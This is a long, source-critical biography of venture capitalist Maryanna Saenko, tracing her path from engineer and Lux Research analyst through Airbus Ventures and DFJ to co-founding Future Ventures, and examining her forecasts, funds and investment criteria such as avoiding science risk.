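# Maryanna Saenko: her career from technology research analyst to co-founder of Future Ventures

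## What did Maryanna Saenko study, and what did she do as a research analyst?

Maryanna Saenko is an engineer from Lviv, Ukraine, who became a venture capitalist in California. She founded the investment firm Future Ventures with Steve Jurvetson, an early investor in SpaceX and Tesla. Before that she worked as a research engineer and then as an analyst, writing market forecasts on drones, robots and driverless cars for large corporations.

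Venture capital is money invested in young companies in return for shares, in the expectation that a few large successes will cover the losses from many failures. A limited partner is an outside investor who puts money into a venture fund but does not choose which companies it invests in. Corporate venture capital is venture investing by or for a large company, partly to serve that company's own plans. Deep tech refers to companies whose products depend on new engineering or science, such as fusion, robotics or gene therapy.

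### Education and first jobs

Future Ventures' biography of Saenko lists three degrees from Carnegie Mellon University: a BS in biomedical engineering, and a BS and an MS in materials science and engineering. A speaker page for RoboBusiness, a robotics conference, gives Cornell for the master's degree, which is almost certainly a mistake. The same page credits her with early investments in SpaceX and Tesla that Future Ventures lists as Jurvetson's, so it is not a careful source. MITCNC's *Maryanna Saenko*, from an MIT alumni club, and a biography from the biotechnology conference SynBioBeta both give Carnegie Mellon for all three degrees, but they share so much wording with the firm's biography that they add little independent evidence. A biography from Q2B, another conference, is more useful because it uses different wording and still gives Carnegie Mellon for her undergraduate and master's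 degrees. It dates from her time at DFJ, a venture firm she joined in 2017.

Saenko described these years in a 2022 episode of the podcast The Full Ratchet, *Support for Ukraine, 3 Measures for Evaluating DeepTech, a 15-year Fund Horizon*. The producers transcribed it by machine, so the exact wording is unreliable. She said that at Carnegie Mellon she did a lot of work in the robotics department, expected to spend her life as a research engineer and scientist, and had no idea what venture capital was.

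Future Ventures adds that her engineering projects included Moon rovers, Mars landers, driverless cars and low-frequency systems for long-distance communication, but doesn't say when or for whom she did the work. The rovers and landers sound more like projects from a university robotics laboratory than from the industrial job that followed, but that is a guess. According to Q2B, she did some of the vehicle work as a research engineer after her degrees, and also worked on tiny electromechanical devices for sending power wirelessly.

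She then spent a short time at MIT, where she decided against a doctorate. She describes herself as a technological generalist, and no topic in her field interested her enough to spend six years on a small part of it. She seems to have left without a degree, since an MIT alumni club's biography of her doesn't list one from MIT and the club would hardly have left it out.

Saenko said she next worked at a large chemical and materials company. Future Ventures says she was a research engineer at Cabot Corporation, which fits that description. She also joined a start-up that "went through some trials and tribulations". She did not name it in the interview, and her official biographies leave it out, so what it made and how long she stayed are unknown.

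### Lux Research

Her next employer, Lux Research, is a Boston firm that sells research on emerging technologies to companies, investors and governments. During her time there, Lux Research and SRI International (2015) listed Lux's services as market sizing, forecasting, technology assessments and roadmaps, and competitive analysis. The business has not changed much since, and Lux now offers to help executives decide where to look for growth and which technologies matter. Berkeley Lab, an American national laboratory, told its scientists that the price of Lux's reports had been prohibitive until the laboratory subscribed on their behalf.

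Much of the work was grading start-ups. According to Coatings World's *Lux Research Highlights Top 10 Innovative Companies from 2015* (2016), Lux profiled 1,189 companies across 20 technology areas in 2015 and gave each a "Lux Take", an overall verdict on its prospects. The scale ran from "Strong Caution" to "Strong Positive", with "Wait and See" for companies whose prospects were still too uncertain to judge. A venture investor makes much the same kind of judgement, but then has to invest money based on it.

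The resemblance goes back to Lux Research's origins inside Lux Capital, a venture firm. Lux Research became independent years before Saenko arrived. She says the founders wanted to hire experts with doctorates, use their research, and also sell it to corporations.

Saenko worked on autonomous systems, which at Lux meant driverless cars, drones and robotics. Her clients were very large companies, and she often dealt with their corporate venture arms. She says she ran the group, and Airbus (2016) wrote in announcing her hiring that she had led it. Lux called her an analyst and lead author in press releases as late as March 2016, and the podcast RoboBriefings introduced her as a research analyst and "member" of the service. Both descriptions could be true, since an analyst can lead a small team. But Airbus may well have got its version from her, in which case she is the only source for the claim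 that she ran the group.

### Her forecasts and how they have turned out

Saenko's first subject was drones. In October 2014 Lux published a report, with her as lead author, based on a model of how quickly businesses would adopt drones given regulations, technical limits, cost and performance. *Commercial Drones Market Will Reach $1.7b in 2025, Lux Research Says* (Phillips, 2014) gives the main results. Lux expected sales of 1.4 million commercial drones in 2025 and a market worth $1.7 billion, including $670 million from sensors. Agriculture would bring in $350 million, utilities $269 million, and oil and gas $247 million. The United States would buy 330,000 drones, and Europe and South America would each buy around 200,000.

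Saenko mainly argued that regulation was holding drones back. At the time, the United States banned all commercial use, while many other countries had no rules. She expected regulators to open thinly populated areas to drones first, which favoured farms and oil fields.

Lux's revenue forecast was much too low. In its *Commercial Drone Market Analysis*, Stratview Research forecasts that annual demand will grow 11.6% a year from 2025 to reach $17.7 billion in 2032. That implies about $8.2 billion for 2025, nearly five times the Lux figure. Stratview also ranks surveillance and monitoring as the largest use, expects precision agriculture to be the likely fastest-growing one, and places more than 40% of 2024 demand in the Asia-Pacific region, which Lux's published summary did not list among the leading buyers. Research firms define "commercial drone" differently, which could explain part of the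 gap, but probably not a factor of five. Lux's two totals also work out to only about $1,200 a drone, which looks cheap for machines meant to inspect power lines and oil installations and may be where the forecast went wrong.

Other forecasters missed in the opposite direction. ABI Research's *Defense and Consumer Drone Makers Set Their Line of Sight* (2016) predicted a small-drone market of more than $30 billion by 2025, with over 70% of it commercial. The commercial part would be at least $21 billion, about two and a half times the figure implied by Stratview's numbers, although ABI counted more kinds of revenue.

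Saenko expected the market for driver assistance to grow rapidly, but thought driverless cars were a long way off. She was lead author of the report behind Lux Research's *The $102 Billion Opportunity for Automation in Cars* (2015), which forecast that the market for driver-assistance systems would grow from $2.4 billion to $102 billion in 2030. Features such as adaptive cruise control and lane merging would make up $73 billion of that, and partial autonomy, such as self-driving on a highway, another $22.7 billion. Software and connectivity would add $527 to the price of a new car in 2020 and $481 in 2030. In the most likely case, fully autonomous cars would not reach the market before 2030, largely because of regulation and "a current lack of prototypes".

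Lux Research had taken the same view a year earlier in *Self Driving Cars an 87 Billion Opportunity in 2030* (2014), based on a study led by her colleague Cosmin Laslau. Engineers grade automation by level. At Level 2 the car can steer and brake while the driver keeps watch, at Level 3 the driver may look away in some conditions, and at Level 4 the car drives itself. Laslau expected 92% of the autonomous vehicles of 2030 to be Level 2, 8% Level 3, and none Level 4. Even his most optimistic scenario, which assumed a technical breakthrough, had only about 250,000 Level 4 cars sold that year.

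Evan Ackerman, the robotics editor of IEEE Spectrum, disputed the remark about prototypes. He replied in *Automation in Cars* that several were already on the road and working reliably, though he agreed that regulation was another matter.

He was right about the technology. BCG's *Autonomous Vehicles* describes large robotaxi fleets already running in some American and Chinese cities. Mark Delaney, an analyst, writes in Goldman Sachs' *Autonomous vehicle market forecast to grow ridesharing presence* that autonomous vehicles "have arrived" in ride-hailing and trucking, though they hold less than 1% of the American ride-hailing market.

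Whether this refutes Saenko depends on what counts as reaching the market. If a car only has to carry paying passengers with nobody at the wheel, the forecast has already failed. The forecast may still hold if the car has to drive itself in all conditions, as Laslau put it, because robotaxis still work only in cities where their operators have set them up. The stricter reading is fairer to a report about car sales, but robotaxis matter more to a client deciding whether to take driverless cars seriously. Saenko did tell such clients to watch Uber, Google and Apple as "wildcard companies" that might create new mobility platforms, and a robotaxi service is roughly that kind of platform.

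Driver assistance spread first, as she expected. Berg Insight (2025) found that 68.6% of cars sold worldwide in 2024 had at least Level 1 automation, meaning help with either steering or speed, and 28.1% met the standard for Level 2. The forecasts for 2030 are harder to judge. According to Goldman Sachs' *Partially autonomous cars forecast to comprise 10 percent of new vehicle sales*, Level 3 could reach up to 10% of new car sales by then and Level 4 about 2.5%. Laslau assumed 120 million cars for 2030, so 2.5% would be three million, twelve times the number in his optimistic scenario.

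Lux later became less optimistic about the size of the market. Lux Research (2021) predicted that the autonomous vehicle market, from Level 2 to Level 4, would reach $50 billion by 2040. Saenko's report had predicted about twice that for driver assistance alone, by a date ten years earlier. The two reports may not count the same products, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

In her RoboBriefings interview, Saenko discussed the most promising uses of autonomous vehicles, including warehouse automation and fleets of self-driving trucks. Goldman Sachs, in its ride-hailing forecast, says commercial fleets still have only a handful of these trucks and expects about 25,000 in 2030.

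Her last Lux report to get a press release was about rehabilitation. Lux Research's *Prosthetic and Therapeutic Robotics to Grow Into $3.6 Billion Market in 2025* (2016) divides the total into $1.9 billion for prosthetic devices, such as bionic arms and legs, and $1.7 billion for machines that help patients recover from strokes or spinal injuries. Saenko attributed the expected growth to ageing populations and a growing number of patients for medical staff to look after. Lux also saw better margins for companies that integrate devices than for those that make the finished product. It is unclear whether the market reached that size in 2025.

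### The client who turned down DJI

Saenko came to think that her clients would not act on the reports however good they were, and this bothered her. Her example is DJI, the Chinese drone maker, whose Phantom Atherton described in *The Week In Drones* as "roughly the Model-T of hobbyist drones". When Saenko told a corporate client about DJI, the client answered that consumer drones were a useless business and that nobody would ever buy one.

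Hobbyists and photographers drove the early drone market, according to Counterpoint Research, as cited in ICT Business' *AI, Autonomy, Services to Unlock $125 Billion+ Opportunity in Drone Industry*. The research firm Gartner estimated that 2.2 million drones were sold in a year, apparently 2016, for $4.5 billion, according to the blog Web Strategist. Those totals, which seem to include consumer drones, already exceed what Lux had forecast for commercial drones in 2025.

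Saenko attributes the client's reaction to incentives. She said she could "write all of the reports on Earth" and the executives would still not act, because acting would threaten their jobs and their existing lines of business. A manager who champions a strange new product is blamed if it fails, and even a successful one may take sales from colleagues. Meanwhile, she kept hearing about venture investors who had backed ideas she thought were clever and then seen them take off. She was struck that they could decide on their own, against the opinion of the market, and she wanted to know where their money came from.

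The explanation is plausible, but the story is weak evidence for it, because Saenko told it after years as a venture capitalist and did not name the client. The client's opinion was also not unusual. Two years after the date she gives, Deloitte's *Drones* still used the heading "high-profile and niche", though it predicted that more than a million non-military drones would be in use.

Most venture capitalists were wary as well. Scott Mayerowitz of the Associated Press reported in *Drone market resembles Silicon Valley's early days* (January 2015) that many of them found drones too risky and too expensive, and that development money came largely from entrepreneurs' own pockets. Saenko told him that founders "get just enough money to make a prototype" and sign up a couple of clients. The exceptions he found included Airware, which had raised $40 million for drone software, and CyPhy Works,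 which had raised $10 million. So only a small number of investors showed the boldness that impressed her, and others missed the market just as corporate executives did.

Her dates do not quite fit either. She places the conversation in about 2013, but Global Venturing reports that she spent only two years at Lux before April 2016, so she would have started around the spring of 2014. Her drone report came out that October. She was speaking loosely about something that had happened most of a decade earlier, and she was most likely off by a year. The "two years" may also be rounded, and she may have joined Lux sooner. In April 2016 she left for Airbus Ventures, the aerospace company's venture fund.

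## How did she become an investor and co-found Future Ventures?

### Airbus Ventures

Airbus, the European aircraft maker, opened its venture fund in Silicon Valley in January 2016, three months before Saenko joined it as an investment partner. The fund had $150 million for start-ups in aerospace, data analytics, drones, security and satellites, as Vanian reported in *Airbus’ Venture Capital Arm Lands in Silicon Valley* (2016). Airbus focused on the same fields and stood to benefit from progress in them. The fund's first announced investment was in Local Motors, an Arizona start-up that wanted to 3D-print cars and aircraft designed by volunteer engineers.

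The limited partners of an independent fund mainly want a good return, but a corporate fund usually has one backer with other reasons to invest. The parent company may want early warning of a technology that could hurt its business, or it may hope to become the start-up's customer and perhaps buy it later. A parent like Airbus can provide the start-up with expertise and large contracts. However, the parent's competitors may be reluctant to become customers, and the parent's support may end if a new chief executive loses interest in the fund.

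Tim Dombrowski, who ran Airbus Ventures and had come from the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, stressed to Vanian that he and his fellow partner would operate independently of Airbus. But Future Ventures describes Saenko's deals there as "strategically aligned with Airbus’ future-of-aerospace initiatives". Both could be true if Airbus chose the fields and the partners chose the companies. Saenko has also spoken of deals she was "trying to bring to Airbus", which suggests she had to persuade someone, though she may have meant only her colleagues at the fund.

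She had never worked as an investor before. She told The Full Ratchet that the people who hired her "took a big risk on me", and that she had the right mix of background, experience and understanding of how to deal with large corporations. She had often dealt with them during her years working with Lux Research's clients.

Trusted Insight's *DFJ Hires New Senior Associate* credits her with leading deals in AirMap, LeoLabs and QC Ware at Airbus Ventures. AirMap made drone traffic management software that showed operators where they could fly and helped them get permission. The investment fits her argument at Lux that regulation was holding drones back, because regulators who let drones fly need a way to track them.

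LeoLabs runs ground radars that track satellites and debris in low orbit, and warns satellite operators about possible collisions. This is relevant to Airbus, which builds satellites. QC Ware writes software for quantum computers, which use quantum physics to do certain calculations that ordinary computers handle badly. The fund had not announced quantum computing as one of its fields, but aircraft makers rely on heavy simulation and would gain a lot from faster computers. QC Ware also organises Q2B, the conference that published one of the biographies of Saenko.

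Global Venturing counted six companies in the portfolio when she left, so if her three deals were all among them, she had brought in half. However, Trusted Insight's notice is only a few lines long and probably repeats information from her or DFJ. Leading a deal inside a fund is also a smaller claim than leading the investment round, where the lead investor sets the price that the others pay.

### DFJ and Khosla Ventures

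Saenko got to know Steve Jurvetson through these deals. A start-up usually raises money from several investors at once, so investors interested in the same unusual companies tend to meet. She says that she and Jurvetson "kept running into each other" over companies she wanted Airbus to back, and that he was one of the few investors willing to take big risks. She doesn't name the companies. In the interview she also calls DFJ the place "where I first met Steve", but the rest of her account makes sense only if they met while she was still at Airbus.

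They became friends, and in 2017 she joined him at DFJ (Draper Fisher Jurvetson) as a senior associate. This was a lower title than her previous one, investment partner. At most venture firms, associates find and analyse companies, principals run deals with the partners' approval, and partners make the final decisions and take a larger share of the profits. But titles aren't equivalent across firms, and an investment partner at a year-old corporate fund did not have the standing of a partner at DFJ. The move also took her from corporate venture capital to the kind of firm that had first made her curious about investing.

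She and Jurvetson were colleagues there for less than a year. CNN (2017) reported on 13 November that he had left DFJ amid allegations of misconduct, which the firm had been investigating since the summer and described as "indirect and second-hand". Xconomy's *DFJ Co-Founder Jurvetson Exits Firm Amid Harassment Charges* reported that Jurvetson denied allegations of sexual predation and workplace harassment and said he had left because of acrimony among the partners. He also announced legal action against people who he said had defamed him with false statements.

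Saenko moved to Khosla Ventures, the firm of Sun Microsystems co-founder Vinod Khosla, and was a principal there in 2018. Little is known about this move. In her Full Ratchet interview, she goes straight from DFJ to founding her own firm, and Future Ventures mentions her time at Khosla in half a sentence without giving her title.

The title of principal comes from MITCNC, whose page heads her biography "Principal, Khosla Ventures" but then says she was "previously" at Khosla. The biography also calls Jurvetson just "Steve", which suggests that somebody copied the text from a Future Ventures page that had already introduced him and left an older heading in place. The title is probably still right, since the club had no reason to invent it and principal is a natural next step from senior associate.

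Future Ventures' biographies of Saenko don't name any investments she made at DFJ or Khosla. She may have had little time to make any, because she and Jurvetson had started their own firm by the end of 2018.

### Starting the firm

Saenko says she and Jurvetson were out for a walk when they began to ask what a somewhat different fund, devoted entirely to deep tech, would look like. She attributes the decision to go ahead to "a mix of ego and hubris and hope". She had been an investor for less than three years, at three firms. Early-stage investments often take a decade to pay off, so it was too early to know whether hers were good.

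Sources disagree about when the firm began. Preqin's *Future Ventures* and Deep Tech Week's *Future Ventures* both give 2018, while the firm's own press release and the directory Venture Capital Archive give 2019. The dates probably refer to different events. A venture firm has to exist before it can raise money. It then spends months collecting commitments from limited partners, and the fund "closes" when they have signed.

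In *Hello, Future!*, Jurvetson (2019) announced the firm and its $200 million fund on 15 February 2019. He wrote that investors had offered more than the fund would accept and that the fund had closed "in record time". Even a quick fundraising would probably have started in 2018. FINTRX's *FUTURE VENTURES* dates the firm's registration with the US Securities and Exchange Commission to 24 June 2019.

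In its launch press release, Future Ventures described Jurvetson as an early backer of "industry-redefining companies" such as Tesla, SpaceX and Planet, which photographs the Earth from satellites. It said Saenko brought her background as a research engineer and experience from "leading firms", which gave her "a thoughtful approach to funding audacious ideas". The release names none of her deals.

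The release also claimed that the team had 25 years of venture experience and a record of investing in start-ups that had created $100 billion of value. Both figures are essentially Jurvetson's. In his post, he counted 24 years of working with investors, a period that included Saenko's three years. He also called her "the most talented investor I have had the privilege of working with" in all that time. He had worked with many investors, but he was also promoting their joint fund.

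The press treated the firm as Steve Jurvetson's. Private Equity International's *Future Ventures overview* still carries the 2019 headline "Steve Jurvetson's Future Ventures raises $200 mln inaugural venture fund". The limited partners were probably also betting mainly on him, given how short Saenko's record was. But she and Jurvetson started with the same title, co-founding partner, and three years after leaving Lux she was one of two people deciding how to invest the $200 million.

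### The funds since 2019

The firm has raised a new main fund roughly every two years. Jurvetson (2021) announced the second in January 2021. Investors again offered more than the $200 million limit, but the firm kept to it. The fund had 100 limited partners, so the average commitment was about $2 million. Saenko said a year later that most of the firm's backers were people who had become wealthy through technology, or family offices, which invest a family's wealth.

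Future Ventures closed a third fund of $200 million in April 2023. According to the firm's *OUR STORIES*, the fund's first investment was in Robust.AI, which builds mobile robots for moving goods in warehouses. The roboticists Anthony Jules and Rodney Brooks founded the company.

Successful venture firms usually raise larger funds each time, partly because they charge fees on the money they manage. TechCrunch, in an article Jurvetson quotes on his blog, asked why Future Ventures had not. Saenko answered that the firm invests only in young companies and starts with cheques of $3 million to $6 million, so it doesn't need larger funds. This roughly fits the firm's target of about 20 companies per fund, as reported by Venture Capital Archive. A $200 million fund would have $10 million for each company before fees, which leaves a few million for later rounds. The same directory puts first cheques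 at $5 million to $20 million, but 20 cheques of $20 million would total $400 million, twice the size of the fund.

Jurvetson announced a fourth fund on 6 May 2025. Its size is unclear, but a guess based on the earlier funds would be another $200 million.

Future Ventures has also raised money outside its main funds. AUM13F's *Future Ventures Management LLC*, a list that draws on SEC filings up to March 2025, includes several side vehicles, which are separate pools of money that a venture firm raises for one company or one theme. They let the firm keep investing in its best companies when the funding rounds grow too large for a $200 million fund. When Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a fusion power company in the first fund's portfolio, raised nearly $1.8 billion in its Series B round, Future Ventures had the right to buy enough new shares to keep its percentage ownership. Saenko said the size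 of that allotment was "a little frightening". AUM13F lists a separate $60 million Commonwealth Fusion fund from around that time, which presumably paid for at least some of it.

| Fund | Announced or filed | Money raised | Assets in AUM13F's list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fund I | February 2019 | $200 million | $480 million |
| Fund II | January 2021 | $200 million | $272 million |
| Fund III | April 2023 | $200 million | $195 million |
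| Fund IV | May 2025 | unclear | not listed |
| Final Frontier (three vehicles) | 2021 to 2023 | $234 million | $491 million |
| Commonwealth Fusion | 2022 | $60 million | $60 million |
| Future Ventures AI | 2025 | $169 million | $305 million |
| PNT 1 | October 2026 | $78 million | not listed |

Before PNT 1, the side vehicles in the table had raised about $463 million, compared with $600 million for the first three main funds. So Saenko's explanation holds for the main funds, but the firm manages far more than their steady $200 million size suggests. The assets in AUM13F's list, including two small side funds left out of the table, add up to about $1.8 billion. Most of that is presumably shares in private companies, which have no market price, so the figures are estimates, not money investors have received.

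The side vehicles also explain why Private Equity International counts eight closed funds when the firm has announced only four. The latest of the eight, dated September 2026, is probably PNT 1. Venture Capital Archive reports that Future Ventures PNT 1 disclosed $78.3 million in an SEC filing in October 2026. Funds generally have 15 days after their first sale to file, so a first sale in late September would fit the October filing. A fifth main fund is less likely because it would have been early by the firm's usual timetable.

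PNT stands for positioning, navigation and timing, the services that GPS provides. The firm's portfolio includes Xona Space Systems, which is building navigation satellites, so the money may well be for Xona. It could also be for ZaiNar, another portfolio company, which locates devices by radio.

### Her position in 2026

Saenko is still one of the firm's two leaders. Future Ventures listed both founders as co-founders in March 2026. Deep Tech Week, which last updated its page in August, calls her co-founder and partner and Jurvetson co-founder and managing director. The difference might mean he has more formal authority, but the firm's own biographies make no such distinction.

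The investment team has grown from two people to three. In 2022 Saenko said that she and Jurvetson did all the vetting of companies themselves, while assistants ran the office. They have since added Nico Enriquez, a principal who ran and sold a start-up and then held a fellowship at the US Department of Energy's advanced research agency. Venture Capital Archive listed the same three people in November 2026.

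Neither the firm's 2026 biographies nor the directories list any current board seats for her. She may well hold several, since investors who lead an early round often join the company's board. The firm was still active in June 2026, when it joined a $28 million investment in Gaussion, a London energy company, according to Fortune (2026).

### Which investments are hers

In July 2026, Future Ventures' website listed Skype, SpaceX, Tesla and Planet among "our early VC investments". Deep Tech Week credits the firm itself with supporting all four. None of the four is part of Saenko's investment record. eBay bought Skype in 2005, eleven years before she became an investor. Vanian (2017) reported in *Tesla, SpaceX Director Steve Jurvetson Leaves VC Firm Amid Sex Harassment Allegations* that Jurvetson was already a director of Tesla and SpaceX when he left DFJ. DFJ had also invested in Planet before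 she joined.

The firm's launch press release and its biography of Jurvetson are more careful, crediting him alone with the investments in Tesla, SpaceX and Planet. "Our" on the website could refer to any investment either partner has ever made, but conference organisers who copy the list have no way of knowing that. Future Ventures may also have bought SpaceX shares later, as the name of its Final Frontier vehicles hints, but buying in 2019 or afterwards would not make it an early investor.

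Future Ventures' website refers to founding investments "representing $1.7 trillion of aggregate value creation", up from $100 billion in the 2019 press release. The biography page attributes the whole $1.7 trillion to Jurvetson. The figure appears to measure how much the companies have grown in value, not how much he or his limited partners earned.

Saenko's own list of investments starts in 2016 with AirMap, LeoLabs and QC Ware. TechCrunch credits her with driving Future Ventures' investments in Commonwealth Fusion, the gene therapy manufacturer 64x Bio and the reproductive health company Gameto. The host of The Full Ratchet also named Commonwealth Fusion and Gameto, and added Earthshot Labs, Beeflow and Verdant Robotics. Both probably got their information from the firm. With only two people making the decisions, leading an investment may mean little more than finding the company or looking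 after it, and Jurvetson also had to agree to it.

Credit for the investment in Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company, is harder to assign. TechCrunch says Saenko and Jurvetson wrote its "very first check" together. Musk put his own money into Neuralink, so this presumably means the first venture investment. It is unclear when they invested and whether the money came from DFJ or Future Ventures. If it came from DFJ, where Saenko was a senior associate, the decision was probably Jurvetson's. If it came from Future Ventures, she can claim as much credit as he can.

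## What does she invest in, and how does she decide?

Saenko's investments range from fusion reactors to bee health. Future Ventures lists her recent fields as nuclear fusion, sustainable farming, women's reproductive longevity, and uses of AI from construction to medicine. Her best-known investment, Commonwealth Fusion Systems, is building a test reactor in Massachusetts.

In farming, Verdant Robotics offers what RoboBusiness calls robotics-as-a-service, which generally means farmers pay for a robot's work instead of buying the machine. Beeflow uses nutrition to strengthen bees' immune systems, so that more colonies survive to pollinate crops.

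Gameto works on reproductive health. According to the TechCrunch article that Jurvetson quotes, the company wants to make egg freezing as routine as a tooth cleaning and nearly as affordable. Deep Genomics uses machine learning to look for drugs that act on RNA, the molecule that carries a gene's instructions to the rest of the cell. Alice Technologies makes software that generates and compares many possible schedules for a construction project. The venture firm NFX's investor directory also lists Saenko in a $20 million Series A for Pumpkinseed Technologies in May 2026.

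Saenko knows the list can look random. In *Choose Investors Who Care*, a 2022 interview on The Sure Shot Entrepreneur podcast, she explained part of it as a chain in which each company taught her something that led to the next. She and Jurvetson first backed Cambrian, a New York company that develops drugs for specific diseases and uses the same trials to measure signs of ageing. Conversations about nutrition with its chief executive, James Peyer, led them to Faeth Therapeutics, which combines diet with cancer drugs. Saenko thought it crazy that cancer doctors tried everything except changing what their patients ate. What she learned there about diet and immunity led to Beeflow.

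This is a sensible way for two people to work. They can't hire a specialist for every field, and they save time by staying close to what they have already studied. But she told the story afterwards, and it explains only the biology investments, not the ones in fusion or construction software.

### How she judges a company

Saenko first asks whether she has seen the technology before. If ten other start-ups are trying the same thing, she and Jurvetson usually decline, because they don't know how to pick the best one. Her example is direct carbon capture. She also told The Full Ratchet that a company can be too far ahead of the market. If no later investor will fund it, it runs out of money however good its technology is.

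In that interview she said the firm's first cheques ranged from $1 million to $10 million, mostly at seed and Series A. The figure of $3 million to $6 million she gave a year later is probably the usual amount rather than the full range. Deep Genomics was an exception, as Future Ventures first invested in it at Series B.

The firm's funds run for 15 years, while most venture funds run for about ten. A fund spends its first years choosing companies, the next few supporting them, and the last few turning its shares into money for its limited partners. In year seven or eight of a ten-year fund, the partners have to start thinking about getting their money back, just when a deep tech company may be starting to sell its product. Saenko says a 15-year fund can buy more shares at that point. She concedes that the longer term doesn't make a huge difference to the companies, though it relieves some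 of the early pressure.

She is less patient about individual rounds. Before investing, she asks how fast the company spends money and what it will have proved when the money runs out. She says some interesting companies spend $50 million in a year and show "effectively nothing". What the company proves should also remove a risk that worries the investors she hopes will fund the next round.

She also asks how quickly a team can build something, test it and improve the design, a cycle she calls the learning loop. Her example of a bad one is a quantum computer that takes six years to build before anyone can test it. By then investors have committed hundreds of millions of dollars without knowing whether the science holds.

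So her strictest rule is not to accept science risk, the risk that the underlying physics, chemistry or biology doesn't work. She will fund a company whose working principle is hard to engineer, but not one that still has to find out whether a brand-new battery chemistry works at all. The distinction is useful because an engineering team can usually learn from a failed attempt and try again, but if the science is wrong, better engineering won't save the company.

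Saenko does much of her checking by questioning founders. She expects the head of an electric aircraft company to know the aircraft's lift-to-drag ratio and battery density without calling an engineer. She distrusts charts in which a start-up beats every competitor on every measure, because almost every design involves a trade-off. She doesn't have a lawyer review a company's patents, since she assumes they are decent and thinks fast innovation matters more.

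The method favours founders who explain things well. Saenko would probably accept that, since she considers explaining the work part of a founder's job, necessary for raising money and recruiting people from other fields. A bigger weakness is that two generalists may not know which questions to ask.

### Commonwealth Fusion Systems

Fusion joins light atoms and releases energy, as happens in the Sun. Commonwealth's test reactor, SPARC, is a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped machine that uses magnets to confine very hot fuel. The fusion power from a given volume rises roughly with the fourth power of the magnetic field, so doubling the field gives about 16 times the power. Stronger magnets allow a much smaller and cheaper reactor.

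Commonwealth planned to make its magnets from a newer superconducting tape, which carries current without resistance even in very strong fields. Nobody had built a magnet of the necessary size from it. In September 2021 the company and MIT tested one that reached 20 tesla, a record for a large magnet of this type. Saenko seems to have called it the world's most powerful electromagnet, which is an overstatement, since laboratories have built smaller magnets with more than twice that field.

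The test mattered because physicists could use decades of measurements from other tokamaks to predict how a machine with such strong magnets would behave. Once the magnet worked, most of the remaining work was engineering: building more magnets, cooling them and fitting them around a vacuum vessel. Saenko said the proof was so clear that banks, and investors who had never thought about energy, were willing to look at the company. It raised $1.8 billion later that year.

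Her account explains those investors' decision better than it explains her own. In *Commonwealth Fusion (CFS) Funding the Future* (Jurvetson, 2025), her partner credits the Series A to Future Ventures and Khosla Ventures, where Saenko had worked in 2018. That round was in 2019, two years before the magnet test. The investment fits her rule only if the firm already considered the physics settled and the magnet an engineering problem. That view was reasonable, but some science risk remains even now. No tokamak has yet released more fusion energy than it took to heat the fuel, and fuel that largely heats itself could behave in unexpected ways.

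In 2025 Commonwealth raised another $863 million from investors including Google, Nvidia and Morgan Stanley. The company promised in *How $863M in new funding fast-tracks commercial fusion power* that this would be its last fundraising before SPARC produced net fusion energy, more energy from fusion than it takes to sustain the process. But on 30 July 2026, with SPARC still unfinished, Commonwealth Fusion Systems (2026) announced a further $1 billion. That brought its total to $4 billion, about 30% of all the money the fusion industry has raised, according to World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion*.

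Few investors specialise in deep tech, so Saenko looks for companies that could become everyone else's "one deep tech investment". Commonwealth Fusion Systems has drawn the kind of backing she had hoped for. Fusion Energy Base's *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises $1 billion* reports that venture capital paid for the company's earlier rounds, but pension funds, sovereign wealth funds and industrial companies anchored the 2026 round.

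In July 2026 Commonwealth's chief executive, Bob Mumgaard, said SPARC was roughly 80% built and that construction should finish in early to mid 2027. The previous September, Jurvetson had put it at about 70% and expected that in 2027 it would generate ten times as much energy as it consumes. At that pace, the remaining 20% would take until about the middle of 2028. Large projects don't advance evenly and both percentages are rough, so the company may still finish on time, but a tenfold gain in 2027 looks optimistic. The tenfold figure also compares the fusion energy only with the heat that goes into the fuel, not with the electricity needed to run the whole site.

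Commonwealth plans to open ARC, a power plant meant to sell electricity, in Chesterfield County, Virginia, in the early 2030s. A ten-year fund that started in 2019 would normally have to wind up in 2029. Future Ventures' first fund can run until 2034, so the longer term could matter here, although the firm could sell its shares earlier.

Saenko is less convincing on why fusion has taken so long. On The Sure Shot Entrepreneur, she blamed much of the delay on regulation and public sentiment and denied that the problem was technical. That explanation fits fission, the process used in today's nuclear plants, much better. Governments have since become enthusiastic about fusion. MIT Energy Initiative's *Funding the fusion revolution* lists commitments of £2.5 billion from Britain and €2 billion from Germany. But fusion power is still not for sale because nobody has a reactor that can produce it.

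### Do her drug companies fit the rule?

Drugs often fail for scientific reasons after years of promising laboratory work. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market, many because they don't work well enough in people. Saenko's examples of science risk include a type of therapy that has never shown an effect on its intended kind of target.

She asks drug companies how they will reach meaningful clinical endpoints, the outcomes a trial measures to decide whether a treatment works, such as survival or tumour size. She and Jurvetson then call friends who work in that area of medicine and ask whether such a result would convince them. This is a good way to find out whether a successful trial would be valuable, but it reveals little about whether the trial will succeed.

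Cambrian reduces the risk by developing several drugs in separate companies, so the business can survive if one fails. It also tests each drug against a particular disease. Those trials can produce results within a few years, while a trial of whether people live longer would take decades. Future Ventures reports that Amplifier Therapeutics, which works with Cambrian, has begun an early human trial of a drug for heart and metabolic disease.

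Moonwalk Therapeutics is harder to reconcile with the rule. It raised $57 million from investors including Future Ventures to develop epigenetic editing, which alters the chemical marks that help switch genes on and off, without cutting the DNA. That is close to the kind of new therapy Saenko said she avoids. Jurvetson may have led the investment, but both partners have to agree on what the firm funds. In medicine, the rule probably means that a treatment needs good laboratory evidence before they invest, but they accept the risk that it won't work in patients.

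### The human frailty test

Future Ventures has said since its launch that it looks for companies that don't prey on human frailty. It doesn't seem to have published a definition of that phrase. Saenko's comments suggest she means businesses that profit from weaknesses their customers would rather not have, such as compulsively checking a phone. On The Sure Shot Entrepreneur she criticised the "attention economy", in which companies make money by holding people's attention. She wanted other venture capitalists to ask whom their investments benefit, but said she might be "screaming into the void".

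The test presumably rules out gambling apps and social networks designed to keep teenagers scrolling. Few such companies are deep tech, so it probably excludes far fewer potential investments for Future Ventures than it would for a general software investor.

It is less helpful with some of the firm's actual investments, because an investor can judge what a start-up intends to sell but has much less control over what customers do with a general tool. MobileCoin offers useful private digital payments, but people can also gamble on the price of its currency. Cheaper egg freezing would give women more choice, but clinics could also sell it to anxious customers who are unlikely to benefit. MosaicML's technology, which Jurvetson praised for making AI models ten times smaller, could support medical research or a chatbot designed to keep lonely people talking.

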